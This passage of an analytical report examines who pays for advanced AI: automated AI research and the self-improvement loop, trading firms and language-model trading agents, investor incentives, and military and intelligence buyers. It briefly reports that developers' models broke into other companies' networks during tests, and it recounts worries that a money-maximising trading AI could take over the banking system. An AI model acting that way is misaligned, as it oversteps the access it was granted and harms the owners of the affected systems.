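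It is much harder to say how productive this workforce is. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that also used a staff survey (METR 2026). METR found that the survey gave little evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

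### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project without help. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives differ from the data it learned from. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on running itself, and a supply of processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

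They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained of arbitrary data choices, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and very unclear writing. Both papers were also longer than the conference allows.

The agents did, however, manage all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checked their results. Among the team's collaborators, nine of the eleven who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

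The agents lacked judgement. In one project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with sensible ideas, some close to the original authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests that could not show whether they would work. AI reviewers then found many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents needed to redesign their studies in response, but they added caveats instead. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in many of the same ways, but it spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

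Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who designed the study are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and better models have come out since. Still, the graders' objections were so basic that bias seems unlikely to explain both rejections.

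Favaro and Clark would say that such projects matter less than they appear to. They argue that AI rarely advances through great insights and mostly by making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, an agent that would fail as an independent scientist could still be very useful to a laboratory. But the agents lacked abilities that employers want in almost any long job, including recognising a failed plan, using criticism and managing a budget. This supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that an AI able to replace researchers could replace most other workers too.

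### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The case for building an AI researcher is strongest if each model speeds up research enough to make the next gain come faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI would keep improving at a rising rate even if the laboratory stopped adding staff and computers. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

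They estimate three links in the loop. "Better algorithms" here means algorithms that need less computing power to reach a given ability. The index is Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

| Link in the loop | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent more research effort improves algorithms by | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent better algorithms raise a model's score on the index by | 0.065 points |
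| One more point on the index raises research effort by | 9 per cent |

The last estimate comes from the staff poll. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI benefited engineers. If output rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point corresponds to a rise in output of about 9 per cent.

If the links are multiplied together, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.56 per cent, which leads to another 0.32 per cent, and so on, until the total approaches 2.3 per cent. On these figures the loop more than doubles the effect of each improvement, but each round adds less than the one before. The loop would sustain itself only if each point on the index added at least 15 per cent to research effort, which over 16 points means a roughly tenfold increase instead of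 a fourfold one.

Naam's old calculation had the same form, with gains that kept shrinking. Both results depend on whether each round of improvement is larger or smaller than the one before.

The new estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. The fourfold gain is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker. But the first link assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a more recent estimate of tenfold. If that is right and all else is equal, each 1 per cent improvement leads to another of about 1.2 per cent, and the loop sustains itself. Research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would lower the figure. The strength of the loop is also changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

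Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Agents may also improve only the parts of the process that are easy to test, until the other parts use nearly all the resources.

The most important unknown is how far better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Erdil and Barnett point to American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the same figure applied to thinking and experiments, and both started with equal weight, unlimited thinking with a fixed number of experiments would raise research output only about fivefold. Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call one attempt to measure it inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could at least ask their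 managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing power.

Using AI to improve AI might also produce systems with uneven abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in the near term for work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than for AI abilities in general. A laboratory could then have AI that is superhuman at optimising algorithms, while the AI it can sell for bookkeeping is still mediocre.

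That would be awkward, because the laboratory's customers are part of a second, slower loop in the same model. Better products bring in revenue to buy processors, which allow more experiments and larger models. Unlike Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have no large older business to pay for their AI researchers' computers, so they depend mainly on selling ordinary work, or on persuading investors that they soon will.

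## What trading firms and investors want

A trading firm doesn't need customers for its AI. If its machine forecasts prices better than other traders do, the firm can profit from the forecasts the same day, without telling anyone how the machine works. Investors, by contrast, pay for machines they may never use, and profit only if somebody else buys the product or the shares. Finance therefore influences AI both by building it and by choosing which other builders to fund.

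### Tyler's super trader

*The Awakening Marketplace* gives Tyler's reasons for ranking traders second to search companies as likely builders of superintelligence. Trading can pay for its own research. James Simons, who used computers to trade, earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007. Trading is also a broad problem, since a war, a harvest or a new drug can move a price. And traders compete continuously in a contest where a small lead decides who wins, so they always want a better machine.

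People and programs already decided together where the world's money went. Tyler expected the programs' share of this work to grow until a network of them across many countries, rather than one giant machine in a bank, did most of it. He thought such a network might benefit more people than a government or military AI would. Others were working on parts of the idea at about the same time. *Ultimate Money Machine* (Kelly, 2007) described Michael Kearns, a computer scientist who was trying to teach a computer to think like a trader at Lehman Brothers, the bank that collapsed in 2008.

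Tyler worried that a money-maximising machine might take over the world's banking system and print dollars, which would produce "lots of money, but little of value". If its owner told it to collect gold instead, it might strip-mine the planet. A target based on a broad portfolio of assets would do less damage, but he thought a complete portfolio would be extremely hard to define.

In *Monsters in the deep?*, the Bank of England's Jonathan Hall similarly likened a badly specified trading agent to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues paperclip production above everything else. He also raised a more immediate danger. A tiny change in prices, accidental or malicious, might flip a model from "buy" to "strong sell", and the people watching could hardly tell whether it had made an error or detected something real. This warning seems more useful than the printing press, because it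 applies to machines with no great intelligence. A fund can also profit from a crash, so its owner may have less reason than a regulator to correct such behaviour.

### Why trading has favoured narrow machines

Traders built superhuman machines, but narrow ones. The Medallion fund of Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, returned an average of almost 40 per cent a year after fees from 1988 through 2023, according to *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024). Fin24 (2016) reported that it ran dozens of strategies as one system, with several million lines of code. As far as outsiders know, that system is used only for trading.

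One reason is that prices are very noisy. Suppose, for illustration, that a program is right on 51 per cent of its trades, and that its gains and losses are the same size. Its owner needs about 10,000 independent trades to be reasonably sure that it is better than a coin toss. That takes 19 years at ten trades a week, but only a day at 10,000 trades a day. Fast trading offers the quick tests that Tyler wanted. A machine that judges companies' long-term prospects gets so little feedback that its owner may never find out whether it works.

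Medallion's history fits this explanation. The fund had two mixed years, switched to shorter-term trading, and made 56 per cent in 1990. In 2020 it gained 76 per cent while Renaissance's public funds had double-digit losses. An investor told Institutional Investor that Medallion and one of the public funds shared software and senior managers. But Medallion held its investments for much less time. It also borrowed more, which raised its returns as markets recovered.

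Noise may limit how well even a superhuman forecaster can predict. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes this point about predicting human societies, but adds that people aren't necessarily close to the limit. A trader only needs to do better than other traders, so even a small improvement in forecasting could be valuable.

Simons believed that Medallion's algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large. He closed the fund to new money in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005, and paid out profits every year to keep it at around $10 billion. If $10 billion had stayed in the fund and grown at 40 per cent a year, it would have become about $290 billion within a decade.

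Large trades spoil their own prices, because buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down. In an invented example, a small trade earns 1 per cent, but every $1 billion traded reduces the return on the whole amount by 0.1 percentage points:

| Amount traded | Profit with ordinary forecasts | Profit with forecasts twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $9 million | $19 million |
| $5 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
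| $10 billion | Nothing | $100 million |
| $20 billion | A loss of $200 million | Nothing |

With ordinary forecasts, the firm can make at most $25 million, however much money it has. If the forecasts become twice as good, it can make $100 million. So a limit on size makes extra money less valuable, but not extra ability. The limit does remove the main advantage of copying. An insurer can use fifty thousand copies of a good claims agent, but fifty thousand copies of a good trader would all try to buy the same shares.

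Successful trading also changes the data that traders learn from. An essay in the finance newsletter Capital Gains gives the example of a trader who can recognise when somebody is selling clumsily. If the sale would have pushed the price down by 1 per cent, the trader buys when it has fallen by half that. The records then show a much smaller fall, so the pattern becomes fainter each time somebody trades on it.

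Secrecy is another reason these machines stay narrow. A trading firm would lose its advantage if it sold its forecasting system, so it has to recover the whole cost from its own trades, whereas a laboratory can spread the cost of a model over millions of customers. The firm therefore has little reason to pay for abilities that don't improve its trades. Secrecy also makes the evidence incomplete. "Almost no one knows what goes on inside" Renaissance, according to BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*, and a firm that had built something more general would probably not announce it.

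### How language models perform as traders

If trading rewarded a broad understanding of the world, language models should be good at it. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized models on three periods of the American stock market. Each agent started with an imaginary $100,000 and paid realistic trading costs. Every fifth trading day, it received prices, news and a list of its holdings, and could buy or sell shares in 56 large companies. The table gives average returns from runs with company names and dates hidden. SPY is a fund that tracks large American companies.

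| | 2026, to 11 November | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| A simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

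The agents lost less than SPY in 2022 mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. In 2020 they sold during the crash and bought back late. On average, they had 69 per cent of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14 per cent at its lowest point and only 42 per cent at the end of June. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant *alpha*, the return beyond what the overall market and common investing styles would have earned. The shares they chose did about as well as random shares from the same industries. Two of the models also traded without headlines and did no worse.

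Wang's precautions help explain why earlier tests often looked better. A simple rule for trading on company news seemed to earn 0.32 per cent per trade when each headline was matched to that day's closing price, even if the headline appeared after the close. With correct publication times, the rule lost about 0.07 per cent. Models may also have learned past outcomes during training. Without any data, GPT-5.6 Luna could say with 75 per cent accuracy whether a share had risen or fallen over 20-day periods of 2022, so the older results may overstate its ability.

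These results don't prove that the agents have no skill. By Wang's estimate of the noise, an agent that truly beat the market by 3 percentage points a year would need about 23 years to show it convincingly. Wang also didn't test the most capable models. But general ability has not helped much so far. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage imaginary portfolios for 50 trading days in 2025. The models made between 1.8 and 6.3 per cent on shares, while the American market rose by about 5 per cent. On Polymarket, where people bet on events, 17 of the 21 lost money. The rank correlation between a model's general rating and its return was 0.05 on shares and −0.38 on Polymarket.

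Trading contests between AI models often have different winners. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen finished first with $12,231 and DeepSeek second with $10,489, while GPT-5 came last with $4,126. Together the six lost about 30 per cent of the money. Grok came fifth, but a newer version won the next season with an average gain of 12 per cent, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. In a later six-week test at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), DeepSeek came last with a loss of 15.1 per cent. The markets and model versions differed, but a buyer could hardly have used one ranking to predict the next.

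The best counterexample is a system by Jia, Yu and colleagues, described in *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026). Its practice account gained 34.5 per cent between March and August 2026, against 14.4 per cent for SPY, though it also had a larger fall during that period. The system combines language-model analysts with a conventional method that buys recent winners, and the account relied on fixed rules when the models were unavailable. A simple trend-following rule also did well in 2026, so the language models may have contributed little to the gain.

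Wang did find that agents follow instructions well. When told to hold 30 per cent in cash in uncertain markets, GPT-5.6 Luna reduced its share in stocks by about 30 percentage points. A trading firm might therefore pay for language models to carry out its rules, read documents or write code. Like any other employer, it would be buying human-level office work. Some individuals already trust agents to trade for them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts in which agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days.

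### A hedge fund that built general models

Few trading firms publish what they spend on AI, but the sums can be large. XTX Markets, a London firm that uses machine learning to forecast prices, has committed more than €1 billion to data centres in Finland. In April 2026 Jane Street, a New York firm, agreed to buy about $6 billion of computing from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers. It is unclear from either figure how much goes on language models, and both firms could spend heavily on forecasting without building general-purpose AI.

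*The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports that High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, spent about 200 million yuan on a computer with 1,100 AI chips, and two years later put 1 billion yuan into another with about 10,000. In 2023 it set up DeepSeek to pursue general AI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, said that the new models had no direct connection with finance, and that a fund that only wanted to trade would need just a few chips. XTX evidently thinks trading needs more chips than that, but Liang's remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that better trading was his motive.

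Liang said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason if he had to. Fortune (2025) reports that High-Flyer had suffered losses after regulatory crackdowns and was under pressure to align itself with China's AI ambitions. The curiosity Liang usually cites and the pressure from regulators may both have mattered. Tyler was partly right, because trading paid for one of the world's best-known AI laboratories. But trading was not the driving problem in his sense, because High-Flyer didn't need general models to trade.

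Liang also said he had not relied on venture capital, which buys shares in young companies, because his plan put research first. Many venture investors, he said, wanted products quickly so that they could sell their shares. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, High-Flyer still fully funded the laboratory when the R1 model appeared, and the laboratory had no plans to raise money elsewhere. By 2026, High-Flyer's funding was no longer enough.

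### Shareholders, lenders and long shots

Liang's experience suggests that a project's chance of getting funded depends partly on the form of finance. In a hypothetical example, a company owes lenders 100 and can choose one of two projects. Project A pays 120 for certain. Project B has a 10 per cent chance of paying 1,000 and otherwise pays 20. The company must pay the lenders first, and the shareholders keep the rest.

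| Expected payment | Shareholders | Lenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Project B | 90 | 28 | 118 |

Shareholders prefer B, although it is worth slightly less overall, because they receive 900 if it succeeds and the lenders bear the loss if it fails. Lenders prefer A because they can never receive more than 100. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this conflict in 1976. In AI, a product with steady sales resembles A, while an attempt at superintelligence looks more like B.

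Sensible lenders will anticipate the problem. If they expect the company to choose B, they must demand 820 instead of 100 to get their money back on average. The shareholders can then expect only 18, when they could have kept 20 by promising to choose A and borrowing on ordinary terms. A company therefore has a reason to accept a loan that restricts what it can do with the money.

The example also shows that owning shares doesn't by itself make people prefer long shots. Without the debt, the shareholders would own the whole 120 or 118 and would narrowly choose A. But venture fund managers often have incentives like those of shareholders in an indebted company. Suppose they invest 100 of other people's money and keep a fifth of any profit. They can expect 4 from A and 18 from B, while their investors can expect 116 from A and 100 from B. A real fund usually bases the managers' share on the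 combined profits of many investments, which weakens the effect, but the managers still gain more from a big success than they lose from a failure.

### Laboratories without products

Safe Superintelligence is close to a pure case of Project B. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in 2024 and said that its first product would be safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025, still without a product to sell, it raised another $2 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion.

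Other well-known researchers have raised money similarly. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, about three months before its first product. In the spring of 2026, Yann LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, and David Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, each raised about $1 billion. Silver's company aims to build AI that learns from experience, as he and Sutton had proposed.

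An investor can accept such a price without thinking success is likely. If superintelligence would make a $32 billion company worth $1 trillion, and failure would make it worthless, a 3.2 per cent chance of success is enough to break even. A failed company may still be valuable, since large firms will pay a great deal for researchers. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Early investors can also sell their shares to later ones at a profit, so a high valuation is weak evidence that anyone expects superintelligence to be built.

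Even Sutskever has become less firm about waiting to release a product. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he might release something earlier, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. A product would also make it easier for his company to raise its next few billion dollars.

The four companies without products had raised about $7 billion in the rounds described above. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, together more than 25 times as much. Most of the money has gone to companies that have both fast-growing sales and a chance of building superintelligence, so investors have not had to choose between A and B.

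### Start-ups that sell AI workers

Many venture investors are backing agents that do existing jobs. They have funded Mechanize and other companies that sell simulated workplaces, as well as companies that sell the agents themselves. In September 2025, Sierra, whose agents handle customer service, raised $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent, raised $400 million at a slightly higher valuation. Sierra often charges only when its agent solves a customer's problem.

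Investors justify these prices by pointing to the size of the market for labour. In *Machine Economy Rising*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, Yang (2026) estimates that AI could affect about $20 trillion of work and that agents already do about 1 per cent of it, or $200 billion. The note also cites an estimate that agents add only $36 billion of net value a year. The two measures differ, but the gap shows how uncertain such figures are. Yang gave 40 agent products an average score of 3.2 out of 5 for autonomy, on a scale starting at 1, so investors are paying for agents that still need a good deal of help.

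Demand is uneven too. Yang cites Ramp data in which the median business spent $10.70 on AI per employee in June 2026, while the top 1 per cent spent $4,883. A start-up may be able to grow quickly by serving a few heavy users, but it cannot assume that every employer will soon spend as much.

Sierra's agent, which answers customers' complaints, resembles Project A, but the company's investors want more than 120. Sierra's valuation was about a hundred times the annual revenue it reported two months later. At that price, investors lose money unless Sierra becomes a very large company. The investment is a long shot even though the machine has ordinary ability, and its success depends more on sales and competition than on superhuman intelligence.

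### Governments as investors

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, can wait longer for returns than most venture funds. Singapore's GIC helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026. The other main investors included Abu Dhabi's MGX, which has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and an arm of the trading firm D. E. Shaw, which shows that a trading firm can profit from general models without building them.

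An investor such as MGX, with shares in several rivals, helps to pay for every upgrade in a contest that may leave none of them ahead. In principle, it should want to limit wasteful competition more than any of the companies does, but its shareholdings are probably too small for it to impose this. Owning part of every leading laboratory is also a simple way to avoid missing the winner.

States may want influence as well as profit. When DeepSeek first accepted outside money in 2026, investors had to put it into a partnership that Liang controlled. They received no votes and could not sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The exception was China's national AI fund, which Outlook Business reports invested around $150 million directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. The fund supplied only about 2 per cent of the $7.4 billion DeepSeek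 raised, so these terms gave the state a say out of proportion to its investment.

In 2023 Liang complained that venture investors were too impatient. He later told investors that he put research into general AI ahead of short-term profit, and they accepted terms that gave them little power to object. By then DeepSeek had famous models and Liang was contributing about $3 billion himself. A founder with a strong record can evidently persuade shareholders to wait for profit, but an unknown founder may have to show them sales.

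### Lenders and data centres

Lenders have put large sums into AI while still seeking predictable repayment. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint company to build the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which raised about $27 billion in debt. Meta rents the site and can leave after four years, but it has promised to cover a shortfall in the site's value, up to a limit. The lenders are therefore relying mostly on Meta's advertising business, and can be repaid even if Meta's plans for superintelligence fail.

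CoreWeave's lenders depend more directly on AI. In July 2025 the company borrowed $2.6 billion to supply computing to OpenAI, secured by its equipment and its OpenAI contract. It pays 4 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, whereas the Hyperion debt pays about 2¼ points above American government bonds. The rates aren't strictly comparable, but lenders evidently wanted a higher return for relying on CoreWeave and OpenAI than on Meta.

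A lender's caution affects the technology less than the example of A and B suggests, because the same data centre can run claims agents in the morning and train an experimental model at night. If a rich tenant guarantees the rent, cautious lenders will finance computers for speculative research, and the tenant's shareholders will bear most of the risk. Debt pushes borrowers without a rich tenant more strongly towards steady sales, because they owe interest every month whether or not the research succeeds.

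### Selling shares to the public

A stock-market listing lets early investors sell their shares without waiting for superintelligence. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day, although the company's losses had far exceeded its sales. Public investors will therefore buy shares in an unprofitable AI company, at least in a good market.

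DeepSeek is preparing to follow them. It aims to file for a Shanghai listing this year, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The article also reports plans for a second fundraising of up to 50 billion yuan, only weeks after the first of about the same size. Fifty billion yuan is fifty times what High-Flyer spent on its larger computer in 2021. Registration records from November list Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state telephone companies among the new investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

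A publicly listed laboratory must report its sales regularly, but outsiders can't easily measure its progress towards superintelligence. Disappointing sales can therefore lower the share price even when the research is going well. Even a founder whom shareholders can't overrule has to worry about the share price, because laboratories pay researchers partly in shares, and a researcher whose pay has just halved may leave for a competitor.

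## What intelligence agencies and armed forces want

Much of the AI that intelligence agencies and armed forces have bought does the work of a clerk or a junior analyst, and they bought it from companies. Yet they look like ideal customers for superhuman AI. They have no shareholders and can pay for machines that will never earn money. Their rivals are other states, so being ahead often matters more to them than cost.

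### Reading, finding flaws and deciding quickly

An intelligence agency collects far more material than its staff can read. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it intercepts a million messages a day, of which ten matter, and that each of its 100 analysts can read 500. If they choose messages at random, they read 5 per cent of the total and find an important one every other day on average. Suppose instead that an AI agent reads everything first. It flags nine of the ten important messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, so the analysts receive about 10,000 messages a day. They have time to read all of these and find the nine that matter, only one fewer than they would find with a superhuman reader that missed nothing.

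The agency therefore gains most from many copies of a reader with ordinary ability. It still has some reason to want a better reader, because a message that an ordinary one misunderstands may be about a bomb, and people who expect eavesdroppers disguise what they mean.

American agencies wanted software that could read intelligence for them long before language models could do the job. PBS published an account of a question-answering system for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. One of the system's builders, who later left because of moral concerns, said it could answer questions such as "What does X think about Y?" By 2026 military analysts were using Claude for similar work. According to Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian summary of a BBC report, they took satellite pictures and drone footage from the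 Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform for organising intelligence. Language models then helped them identify targets and write summaries for their superiors.

An attacker can use a software flaw only until someone repairs it, so attackers and defenders race to find the same flaws. *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities* (Boone and Hearn, 2015), a history published by the NSA, similarly describes code-making and code-breaking as work "where only first place counts".

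In another invented example, a program has 20 flaws. The attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, and the defender finds and repairs each with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is 1 − (1 − 0.5 × (1 − *d*))²⁰.

| Share of flaws the defender finds | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 40% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 88% |
| 95% | 40% |
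| 99% | 10% |

Going from 95 to 99 per cent is worth little in a capped task, but a defender who finds 99 per cent of flaws instead of 95 removes three-quarters of the remaining risk. If the attacker improves until it finds every flaw, the risk to a defender who finds 95 per cent rises from 40 to 64 per cent. Attackers and defenders therefore both have reason to keep paying for ability well beyond the human level. The NSA does both jobs, breaking into foreign networks and defending American ones. Whenever it finds a flaw, the government has to choose between having it repaired and keeping it for later use.

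Armed forces also want to decide faster than their opponents. Warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically since about 1980, because sailors would react too slowly. These guns do one narrow task, and a highly intelligent model that reasons for ten minutes would be useless in their place. But fast systems are dangerous if they are unreliable. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which classify aircraft automatically, shot down one British and one American jet, killing three airmen. A warning system that checks the sky once a minute makes more than 525,000 judgements a year, so an error rate of one in a million would produce a false alarm about every two years.

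### Why adoption is slow

Agencies keep their most sensitive material on networks with no connection to the internet. A developer has to install its model there and find engineers with security clearances to maintain it. When the model fails, the agency may be unable to tell the developer what happened, because the question it was asked is secret. Secrecy also hides failures from Congress and the public. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* complains that both often can't find out what types of system the Pentagon is adopting, or whether those systems work.

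Ordinary procurement suits aircraft carriers better than AI models, because the Pentagon plans its budget about two years ahead and a laboratory may replace its best model four times in that period. Sellers also have to agree with the government on who may use the data. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* warns that a proposed rule could give the government broad ownership of customised software, which a company would want to keep.

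The Pentagon has created ways to bypass its own purchasing rules. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, describes a programme called Tradewinds. A company submits a video of up to five minutes, and if a panel accepts it, officials can buy the product without a further competition. Such a short video is a poor way to learn how often a product fails. Some contracts took less than a week. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon used the programme to seek products that promoted "responsible" AI. This year it is seeking products that make forces more lethal and agents that help to select targets.

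Armed forces also need someone to answer for what they do. A Pentagon directive, last updated in 2023, requires weapons designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it does not ban autonomous weapons. Officers who will have to justify a strike need recommendations they can check in the time available. If nobody on the staff can follow a superhuman plan, it may be less useful to them than a decent plan they understand.

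### What public research money produced

Governments paid for AI research decades before it had many customers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958 as ARPA, supported the early AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In 1983 it began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its goals included building a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles. The initiative missed most of its goals, but later programmes did better. A DARPA project to build an office assistant led to Siri, which Apple bought in 2010, and many of the engineers who built Google's driverless cars had learned how in DARPA's races for such vehicles.

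The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) has done similar work for the intelligence agencies since 2006. It has paid for speech recognition in languages with few recordings, which helps agencies that collect more than they can translate. It has also paid for tournaments to find out who forecasts world events best. In-Q-Tel, which the Central Intelligence Agency helped set up in 1999, buys shares in young companies whose products might be useful to intelligence agencies. It backed Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth, and invested about $2 million in Palantir, which now operates Maven.

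In Tyler's terms, agencies supplied the driving problem for several of these technologies, and companies found the larger use. Agencies did not supply the driving problem for language models. Google researchers published the basic design in 2017, and companies paid to scale it up.

### Tyler's case for the NSA

Tyler took seriously the possibility that the NSA would build a superintelligence, because the intelligence agencies had computing power, some of the cleverest people in the world and extremely hard problems to solve. But he had difficulty imagining the budget proposal for such a project. He thought most of DARPA's projects looked half-hearted, including Deep Green, the battle-planning system he considered its closest to superintelligence. He believed governments had influenced the field mainly by funding universities, while companies did most of the development. If the NSA did build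 a superintelligence, he thought the agency might keep it "chained up in their underground basements" for as long as it could.

The history of computing already supported his view. The introduction to Burke's *It Wasn't All Magic*, another NSA history, quotes a remark that the agency kept pace with the computer industry in the 1960s, began to lose ground in the 1970s and struggled to keep up in the 1980s. A company that sells to many customers can spend more on development than even a rich agency with only one.

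*Narrow AI Nanny* argues that narrow AI could be enough to give one state a decisive advantage over all others, and that this is most likely to happen in the secret service of a nuclear power. The first claim is plausible in code-breaking or hacking, where a narrow lead can give access to many systems. The second claim has held up poorly, because the strongest known hacking ability came from general models that companies trained to write software.

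Outsiders can't rule out that the NSA has secretly built a better model than the companies have, but it would need a lot of hardware, which it would also have to hide. The agency's Utah data centre was designed for 65 megawatts, while the biggest AI data centres now draw hundreds. The Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, has also worked hard to get models from companies, which suggests it doesn't have a better one of its own. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the NSA might hide a model even from the rest of the department.

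The money makes Tyler's doubts about the budget look reasonable.

| Spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Four Pentagon AI contracts of 2025, combined ceiling | 0.8 |
| DARPA, all subjects, one year | about 4 |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 | 13.4 |
| All American intelligence, 2024 | 106 |
| Capital spending that four technology firms plan for 2026 | about 730 |

Most of the request for autonomous systems was for vehicles such as drones, and most of the intelligence budget goes to satellites, staff and other non-AI spending. The four firms spend the value of the four contracts about every ten hours.

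### The Pentagon as a customer

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop agents for "a variety of mission areas", from fighting and intelligence to ordinary administration, and called this a "commercial-first approach". The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reports that the two-year agreements use a flexible type of prototype contract that falls outside the standard procurement rules.

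*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon and the companies share information with each other, so the Pentagon was buying advice as well as software. The companies were to help it foresee the risks of coming models and "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubted that the companies were fit to help, because their own models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Her objection is a serious one, but the people training the next generation of models probably know more about it than anyone else.

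The Pentagon has since widened its choice of suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on secret networks, but gave almost no contractual detail, as Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). ChatAI's *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Companies for Classified Work, Leaves Out Anthropic* (2026) names seven, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. For everyday work, staff have a portal that at first offered Google's Gemini. The portal added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Having several interchangeable suppliers gets a buyer lower prices and makes it harder for any one supplier to refuse its demands.

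### Anthropic's two limits

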